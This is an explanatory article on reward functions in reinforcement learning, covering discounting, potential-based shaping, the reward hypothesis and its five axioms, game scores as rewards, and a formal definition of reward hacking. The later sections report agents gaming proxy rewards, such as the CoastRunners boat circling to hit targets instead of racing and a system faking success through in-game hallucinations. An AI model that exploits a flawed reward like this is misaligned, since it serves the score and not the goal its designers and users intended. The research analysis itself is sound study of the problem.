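# Reward functions: how they state an AI system's goal, and what changes when the reward must be learned

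## What is a reward function, and how does it state a goal?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its environment. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to make the total of those numbers large. The designer supplies the numbers but does not tell the system which actions to take. The system tries different actions, and a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards those that led to higher numbers. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and the video game Dota 2, race simulated cars and control robots, and, more recently, to improve the answers of large language models.

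A designer uses the reward function to give an AI system its goal. In a game, the reward can be the score. Most other tasks have no score, so someone has to write the reward function by hand, or a program has to infer it from what people do, say or choose. This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that every goal can be expressed as maximizing a sum of numerical rewards.

### Agent, environment and return

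The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions. The *environment* is everything the agent cannot change at will. For a robot, this includes its own motors. The environment always includes the calculation of the reward, because an agent that could rewrite its reward would have no task left. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) and the reward is a *Markov reward*.

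The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the environment or the policy involves chance, the agent maximises its expected return.

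### A corridor with two exits

For example, an agent might move left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, starting in cell 1. Reaching cell 0 gives a reward of 1, reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 3, and either one ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

Going left takes one step, so the reward isn't discounted and the return is 1. Going right takes three steps, with rewards 0, 0 and 3, so the return is $3\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return for going right is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so the agent should go right. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, it is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent should go left. The two returns are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.58.

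The rewards at the exits are the same in both cases, but changing the discount factor changed which exit the agent should head for. So the discount factor is part of the goal, although it often looks like a technical setting. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, treats it as something the designer chooses, like the reward function.

According to Murphy, the discount keeps the return finite when an interaction could go on forever, and it favours rewards that come soon. A discount factor of 0.9 can also be read as a 10% chance that the interaction ends after each step. The interaction in the corridor then has an 81% chance of lasting until the agent makes the step into cell 4.

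With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so in cell 2, where neither neighbouring cell gives a reward, it has no reason to prefer one direction. With a factor of 1, delay does not reduce the total reward, so an agent that shuffles back and forth for a thousand steps before entering cell 4 does as well as one that walks straight there. Murphy also finds, in a similar corridor with a single rewarding exit, that every action in every cell has equal value without discounting, and that the shortest path is best with a factor of 0.9.

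### Reward, value and utility

A reward is the number the agent receives for a single step, while the *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. Stepping from cell 1 into cell 2 earns a reward of 0, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and the best policy, cell 3 has a value of 3, cell 2 has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and cell 1 has a value of 2.43. With the same rewards, an agent that tossed a fair coin at every step would get an average return of only about 1.18 from cell 1. The designer sets the rewards, but values also depend on the environment and the policy. Most of the work in a reinforcement learning algorithm goes into estimating values.

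*Utility* is an older concept from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that a rational chooser prefers the option with the highest expected number. Murphy notes that choosing a policy to maximise expected reward is a case of maximising expected utility. The return is what corresponds to utility, though, because it scores a whole course of action, while each reward contributes only one step's share of that score. Utility is also more general, because it can rank whole histories in any order, whereas a return must be built up from rewards at each step. The debate over the reward hypothesis is mainly about how much that restriction rules out.

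Because the agent maximises average return, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. An even chance of a return of 0 or 4.86 counts the same as a certain return of 2.43. A designer who assigns a reward of 3 to one exit and 1 to the other is therefore also specifying, intentionally or not, how much risk is worth taking to reach the better exit.

### The jobs of a reward

A reward function states the task and guides the learner during training, when rewards are its only sign of whether it is doing well. After training, the same function usually serves as the measure of success. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) quotes Sutton and Barto, who write in their standard textbook that an application's success depends on how well the reward frames the designer's goal and how well it assesses progress towards that goal. A reward function that meets one of these demands may not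 meet the other.

In the corridor, for example, a learner that begins by stepping at random from cell 1 reaches cell 4 before cell 0 one time in four, which is often enough to discover the larger reward. If the far exit were at cell 1,000, the same learner would get there first only one time in a thousand. The reward would still state the task correctly, but it would be nearly useless as guidance. This problem is called *sparse reward*, and the usual remedy is to reward progress along the way.

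OpenAI added such hints to the reward for its Dota 2 system. According to Mathewson, the reward was a weighted combination of many signals from the game, with weights that Dota experts had chosen, and the team also tried a reward based only on wins and losses. With that simpler reward, training ran an order of magnitude slower and partly stalled midway. This was one experiment on one game, but the size of the difference explains why designers so often add hints.

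A hint added to the reward can become part of the task. Abel and Herrmann (2025) illustrate this with chess in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture. The plain reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A designer trying to help adds smaller rewards, which Abel and Herrmann call breadcrumbs: 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Without discounting, a player who takes the queen, both bishops and all eight pawns and then loses scores 0.7. A draw with none of those captures scores 0, less than the loss, even though a draw is the better result in chess.

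The *intended objective* is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in its place during training. In the chess example, the intended objective is to win, and the version with breadcrumbs is a proxy. A proxy can go wrong even without extra rewards. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the corridor to reach cell 4, sets a reward of 3 at that exit and 1 at the other, and leaves the discount factor at 0.5. The best policy under that proxy is to walk left.

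An agent can score the maximum on a proxy reward that is wrong, and an evaluation that reuses the proxy cannot reveal the error. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) separates two functions for a related reason: an original reward that specifies the task, and a designed reward that a teacher creates to speed up learning. The learner trains on the designed reward, and Devidze measures its performance by the original one. This reveals when the designed reward distorts the task, but not when the original reward misdescribes it.

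### Potential shaping: hints that leave the task alone

Adding rewards to help an agent learn is called *reward shaping*. Careless shaping can make the wrong behaviour optimal, even in a task as simple as the corridor. Say the designer tries to guide the agent towards cell 4 by adding a reward of 1 for every step to the right, with a discount factor of 0.9. Walking straight to cell 4 then returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 5.14. But an agent that walks to cell 3 and then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever gets the extra reward on every second step, for a return of about 5.74, so the best policy never reaches cell 4.

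In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint that avoids this. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates the construction. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$ for every state, which one can picture as a height on a landscape. Each time the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds to the ordinary reward the amount

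$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

that is, the discounted potential of the place the agent has arrived at, minus the potential of the place it left. A step uphill earns something, and a step back down costs something.

To see what this does to the return, add up the extra payments along any route $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting each for its delay. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and the same happens at every later state on the route. Only the two ends survive:

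$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the first term vanishes too. If the episode never ends, the first term still shrinks to zero, as long as the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The total discounted reward of every route from that start therefore shifts by the same constant, so the best route is still the best.

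We can check this in the corridor example by assigning potentials of 1, 2 and 3 to cells 1, 2 and 3, and 0 to both exits, with the discount factor still at 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Addition | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

Going left now returns 0 instead of 1. Going right returns 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.43 instead of 2.43. Both returns have dropped by 1, the potential of the starting cell, so going right is still better by 1.43. The learner now gets a positive reward on its first step to the right, before it has reached cell 4 by chance. Moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 no longer increases the return, because the step from 2 to 3 adds 0.7 and the step back adds 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2.

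Without the condition on the exits, the hint can change the goal. For example, if the potential of cell 0 is 2 instead of 0 and everything else stays the same, the left route returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8, which is more than 1.43.

Abel and Herrmann give the theorem in its strong form: a shaping function preserves the optimal policy if and only if it has this potential form. The "only if" applies to additions that must be safe *whatever* the environment does. In a particular environment, other changes can be safe too. In the corridor at a discount factor of 0.9, raising the prize at cell 4 from 3 to 3.1 is not potential shaping, but it leaves every best action the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states that adding potential shaping to any reward function, under any rule for how states follow one another, does not change the set of optimal policies. A designer who knows the environment well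 can use other additions, but in reinforcement learning the designer normally doesn't know it and can rely only on potential shaping.

Wiewiora showed that for many algorithms, potential shaping amounts to a first guess about which states are good. These algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which are running estimates of the return from taking a certain action in a certain state. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate with the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and corrects part of the difference. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values for each state. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections. They also choose actions with identical probabilities under any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values in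 a state, which covers nearly all the rules in use. A poor guess doesn't change the best policy, but it can make the search for that policy very slow.

The ideal guess is the value function itself. If the corridor's true values, 2.43, 2.7 and 3, are the potentials, every step to the right has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every step to the left has a negative one. An agent could then choose correctly by comparing only immediate rewards. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train anything, but Devidze's teacher knows them and uses them to help a learner that does not. The exits now give rewards of −1.43 and 0. Nobody could infer the original rewards of 1 and 3 from those two numbers alone, yet both reward functions have the same best policy in every cell.

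## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be adequately described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

The later paper *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, argues something that sounds similar, that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, serve the maximisation of reward. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can state, while this claim is about which abilities come from maximising one. Either could be true without the other. Rewards might be able to state every goal even if no agent became intelligent by maximising one, and an agent might become intelligent by maximising one rich reward even if some goals could not be written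 as rewards.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the older claim matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If this definition is right, and every goal can be written as a reward to maximise, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

### What it takes to state a goal

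Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what we require of the reward. If we require only that one desired policy earns the most reward, and that policy picks a fixed action in each state, then the hypothesis is trivially true, because we can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. But this reward doesn't help a designer who doesn't already know the right policy.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the right order. They do this because a learner in a complex environment almost never finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters too.

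Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, where a *history* is the sequence of observations and actions in an interaction. This definition does not mention the environment. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good a gamble. They proved that a Markov reward can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The discount factor in their theorem may vary from step to step.

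### The five axioms

Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

*Completeness* means that, of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. The axiom allows ties but rules out having no view on how the two compare. A designer who wants a system to be both just and merciful, but thinks these values can't be weighed against each other, has a goal that violates completeness.

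*Transitivity* means that preferences don't run in a circle. Circular preferences can easily arise. Suppose a delivery company compares routes on speed, cost and safety, and prefers whichever route wins on two of the three. Route A ranks first on speed, second on cost and third on safety. On the same criteria, route B ranks third, first and second, and route C ranks second, third and first. The company then prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and no set of scores can match all three preferences.

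*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Limits on averages break this axiom. Suppose a firm wants as much income as possible from a robot, provided that expected damage is no more than 1. Option A earns 1 and does no damage. Option B earns 4 but does damage of 2, which exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works. Option B then earns 2 on average and does average damage of 1, which is within the limit, while A earns only 0.5 on average, so the firm prefers B. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal from a *constrained MDP*, the usual model for maximising one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit.

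*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A goal breaks this axiom if it treats one outcome as infinitely bad. If C is that outcome, no gamble is exactly as good as B, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B.

*Temporal γ-indifference* is the axiom that Bowling and colleagues added. It concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different histories, $A$ and $B$. Write $t \cdot A$ for the history that starts with $t$ and continues with $A$, and $u$ for the utility of a history. The axiom then amounts to

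$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

The factor $\gamma(t)$ depends on the step, not on what follows it, so a step can weaken or erase a preference about the future but can't reverse it. The goal "use each of two actions once" breaks the axiom because action 2 is the better continuation after action 1, and action 1 is better after action 2.

If all five axioms hold, the utility of a history has the form

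$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. This is the ordinary return, except that each step may have its own discount factor. A factor of 0 ends an episode, since nothing after that step counts. The preference determines the rewards up to a positive multiple.

If a goal satisfies only von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history still has a utility, and a reward can still express the goal. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the utility of the history so far. When these rewards are added without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, as in potential shaping, and the total is the utility of the whole history. But calculating these rewards requires a complete record of the past. For the reward to depend only on the current step, the goal must also satisfy temporal γ-indifference.

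### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. They found such cases for three kinds of task, in environments with finitely many states and a given discount factor. The first kind is a set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for best while every other policy does worse. The second is an ordering of policies, and the third is an ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

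One of their examples is small enough to prove here. An agent alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever it does, and has two actions in each. The task is to use action 1 in exactly one of the two states. Let $V(a,b)$ be the return, starting from X, of the policy that takes action $a$ in X and action $b$ in Y. Since the actions don't affect where the agent goes, the return is a sum of one term for each state:

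$$V(a,b) = \frac{r(X,a)}{1-\gamma^2} + \frac{\gamma\, r(Y,b)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The two acceptable policies are (1,2) and (2,1). Between them they use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable policies. The totals are therefore equal:

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).$$

Now suppose that both acceptable policies are best, with a return of $M$ each. The returns of the unacceptable policies then add up to $2M$. Neither can be above $M$, so both equal $M$, and all four policies are best. Requiring only that each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one doesn't help, because the acceptable policies' returns would then add up to more than the unacceptable policies' returns, and the equation says the two sums are equal.

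A more familiar task of this kind is to cross a grid while always moving in the same direction. Any of the four directions is fine, but moving east in one square is right only if the agent also moves east in the others, and a Markov reward cannot depend on what the agent does in other squares.

The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it informally as a claim about every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can express any set of acceptable policies.

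### Checking whether a reward exists

For a known finite environment, a computer can decide whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues use the fact that the return is linear in the rewards. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's return is the sum of $\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The environment and the policy determine the values of $\rho$, so only the rewards are unknown, and each requirement that one policy have a higher return than another is a linear inequality in those rewards.

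Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, then searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the method only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which keeps the running time polynomial.

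Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would encounter such a task.

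Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

Skalse and Abate describe a natural class of goals with this problem, which they call *modal* tasks because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A designer who knows the building could find every trap, meaning a room with no way back, and attach a reward of −1 to entering it. The same reward would be wrong in a building with traps in different rooms. Skalse and Abate proved that for any modal task in a given environment, some ordinary reward matches the task, but no single reward matches it in all environments unless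 the task doesn't depend on the environment. Listing the traps also requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to work without.

### One number for several objectives

Silver and his co-authors wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse and risk-seeking attitudes. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that one number can represent a weighted sum, but objects that weighted sums rule out some reasonable compromises.

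Suppose an agent has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their weighted sums are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so the balanced option never has the highest sum, whatever the weights. Yet someone who cares most about the lower score would choose it. They could also toss a coin between the two extreme options, which gives an average of 5 on each objective, but each run would then score 0 on one of them. This is acceptable only if the scores need to balance on average rather than in every run.

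Skalse and Abate proved that if a Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives' separate rewards also gives that order. Apart from degenerate cases, this means that no Markov reward can express the goal of maximising the worst-scoring objective, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

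Skalse and Abate's result on risk conflicts more directly with what Silver and his co-authors wrote. A cautious person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the return. The certain return then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate showed that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot adjust the individual rewards so that the new return is the square root of the old one. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and the square root does not have that form. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and the state may not record that.

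Limits on averages cause a different problem. In the robot example, the firm's best plan is to toss a coin between options A and B, which earns 2.5 on average with expected damage of exactly 1. Under a single reward, the value of a coin toss is halfway between the values of the two options, so the toss can never beat both. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply this to animals. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk below a survivable limit might do best by foraging half the time. The problem comes from drives that work as limits. They concede that merely having several drives is no problem, because a fixed formula could combine them into one number.

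Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent learn, even when a single reward could express the same goal. An agent that receives only the total can't tell how much each objective contributed to it. If it receives each objective's reward separately, it can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change.

### Rewards in order of priority

One alternative keeps completeness, transitivity and independence but drops continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a preference's utilities are then lists of numbers, compared like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extended this result to decisions made step by step. They also worked out the case of a single outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any extra chance of it.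 Two numbers are enough in that case. The first tracks the probability of avoiding the outcome, and the second tracks the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

With an ordinary penalty of 1,000 for an accident, by contrast, an agent will accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of an accident for any gain above 0.001. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the agent accepts for a given gain, but never to zero. But in a known environment with finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies pick a fixed action in each state, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. A large enough penalty then makes the same policy best as the two-number reward does. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

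They also showed that, with suitable discounting, an agent with ranked rewards always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Constrained MDPs lack this guarantee because they violate independence as well as continuity. But an agent that follows a strict ranking will give up any amount of its second objective for the slightest gain in its first, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

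### Defending the hypothesis

One reply to the counterexamples is that their states contain too little information. In the two-state task, the designer can split Y into two states, "Y after action 1" and "Y after action 2", and give a reward of 1 for taking the other action in each, so the task now has a Markov reward. Likewise, if the state includes the total collected so far, the designer can give a reward equal to the square root of the total at the end of an episode, which produces the cautious behaviour. Silver and his co-authors' claim about risk is correct for agents with such a state.

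Taken to its limit, this reply means treating the whole history as the state, which makes learning hard. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, so a learner would almost never see the same one twice. A larger state also fixes only failures of temporal γ-indifference. However much the agent remembers, a limit on average damage still violates independence, and an infinitely bad outcome still violates continuity.

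Another reply treats the axioms as standards of rationality. Psychologists have long known that people's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals might still be rational even when the way they pursue them is not. This answer is convincing for transitivity, since people who discover that their preferences run in a circle usually want to fix them.

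It is less convincing for independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence rules out this pair of preferences, yet it doesn't seem foolish to care about certainty. Temporal γ-indifference is hardly a standard of rationality, since it isn't irrational to want a robot to keep going in whichever direction it started.

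Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, and should know what they may be giving up. They add that preferences are only one way to describe goals.

### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho develop this comparison with language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward would leave the agent with the same goal. In their account, rewards are a notation for a preference between policies. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preference, much as an active sentence and its passive version describe the same event. Potential shaping then rewords a goal without changing its meaning.

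The reward hypothesis can be treated as a question about how much rewards can express compared with other notations, such as temporal logic, which can state directly that one event must follow another. Markov rewards can't express every goal, but they are easy to calculate with because an algorithm can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that come next.

Abel and Ho point out that the choice of notation can matter even when the meaning is nearly the same. Someone who wants to eat out less could also describe the goal as cooking at home more. Cooking at home more is easier to plan for, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

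## What makes a game score a good reward, and why do most tasks lack one?

Go is among the hardest board games to play well, but its reward is easy to write. Mathewson reports that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. This reward doesn't specify how to play well. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the game from records of human play or by playing against themselves.

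A reward is *transparent* if anyone can read its rule and compute its value exactly from the record of what happened. The test is whether the rule is written down, covers every way the game can end, and lets a program compute the reward quickly and without error. Go's reward passes this test. Because winning is the purpose of the game, this proxy reward is also the same as the intended objective, which transparency alone doesn't guarantee.

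### Scoring Go by program

Human Go players usually stop when both think the result is settled, then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning the opponent could capture them. A program needs a rule that scores every final position without this agreement. Mathewson notes that AlphaGo and its successors trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which define a computable score for any game. Each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board, plus one for each empty intersection from which paths of empty intersections lead only to their stones.

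For example, suppose Black's stones fill the third column of a five-by-five board, White's fill the fourth, and the rest is empty. Black scores 5 stones plus the 10 empty points on the left, and White scores 5 stones plus the 5 empty points on the right, so Black wins by 15 to 10. If a single white stone is added in the middle of the first column, human players who agree that it is dead would take it off and count 15 to 10 again. Under Tromp-Taylor, the nine empty points around it now connect to both colours and count for nobody, so White wins by 11 to 5. A program trained on this score has to learn to capture such stones before it stops playing. Mathewson adds that the rule sets for Go differ only in rare cases.

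AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, maximised its probability of winning. If that probability is $p$, the average reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so maximising one maximises the other. A win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty.

Chess also has draws, so someone has to decide what a draw is worth. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As with the corridor's two exits, the spacing of these numbers determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a player can either accept a draw or play on with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The player should accept the draw under AlphaZero's reward, but play on under football's scoring of 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw.

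A reward that comes only at the end of a game is sparse, but self-play largely solves this problem, because a beginner who plays against an equal wins about as often as it loses. AlphaZero started from random moves. Its practice games were generated by 5,000 specialised processors, and a program could score them without a human judge. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and it lost none of the games in a 100-game match.

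### When the score is not the purpose

The fit is looser in video games. In the Atari games that became a standard test of reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the change in the score. Without discounting, the agent's return is the sum of these changes, which equals the final score a human player would see on the screen.

DeepMind's original Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned many Atari games with the same settings. Scores differ enormously in scale from game to game, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that suits them all. DeepMind therefore clipped the rewards, replacing every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 and leaving 0 alone. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where each rally is worth one point. In other games, the clipped reward is as transparent as the score but can state a different goal. For example, if a player must choose between five targets worth 10 points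 each and one worth 1,000, the five small targets earn a clipped reward of 5 and the large one earns 1, although the small ones add only 50 points to the score.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the score was a poor reward. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

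The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the race. Yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The same kind of search also produced AlphaGo's most famous move, a stone on the fifth line, although Go players learn to play that kind of move only on the third or fourth. An unexpected way to win at Go still achieves the goal, whereas CoastRunners rewarded an unexpected way to score that was worthless to the people who wanted a race.

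Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. In one, a game-playing system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. Dharna and colleagues distinguish systems that exploit a flawed reward from systems that break a constraint the designers thought the environment enforced. Because they looked for surprising cases, we can't use their collection to estimate how common such failures are.

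### A formal definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal property of two reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the intended reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

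$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and the intended reward are *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the intended return. They can still differ, because two policies may have equal returns under one reward but not under the other. The definition assumes that some Markov reward expresses the intended objective, which isn't true of every goal.

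Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice of rooms. It ignores the kitchen's value, but it never reverses the true order of two choices.

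The proxy that looked safe is hackable if the robot can act at random. Policy A cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else, and policy B always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives A 0.5 and B 0, while the intended reward gives A 0.5 and B 1, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this nearly always happens. Their result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the set of all *stationary* policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if at least one gives every policy the same expected return, or both rank all the policies in the same order. The second case includes a reward and the same reward with potential shaping added.

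The proof is short for policies that can remember the past. Suppose an intended reward and a proxy are unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin toss at the start can mix these two policies, choosing the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily from the lowest possible to the highest under each reward. Any other policy therefore has the same return as one mixture under the intended reward and as one mixture under the proxy.

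Suppose a policy ties with the mixture at $\lambda = 0.3$ under the intended reward and at $\lambda = 0.5$ under the proxy. The mixture at $\lambda = 0.4$ is then better than the policy under the intended reward but worse under the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, each policy must tie at the same $\lambda$ under both rewards, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

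Stationary policies need a different argument because they have no memory, so they can't make a random choice once and stick to it. In a corridor, such a policy would have to choose at random again at every step. Skalse and colleagues get the same result from the fact that returns are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The result still holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action in each state at least 99% of the time.

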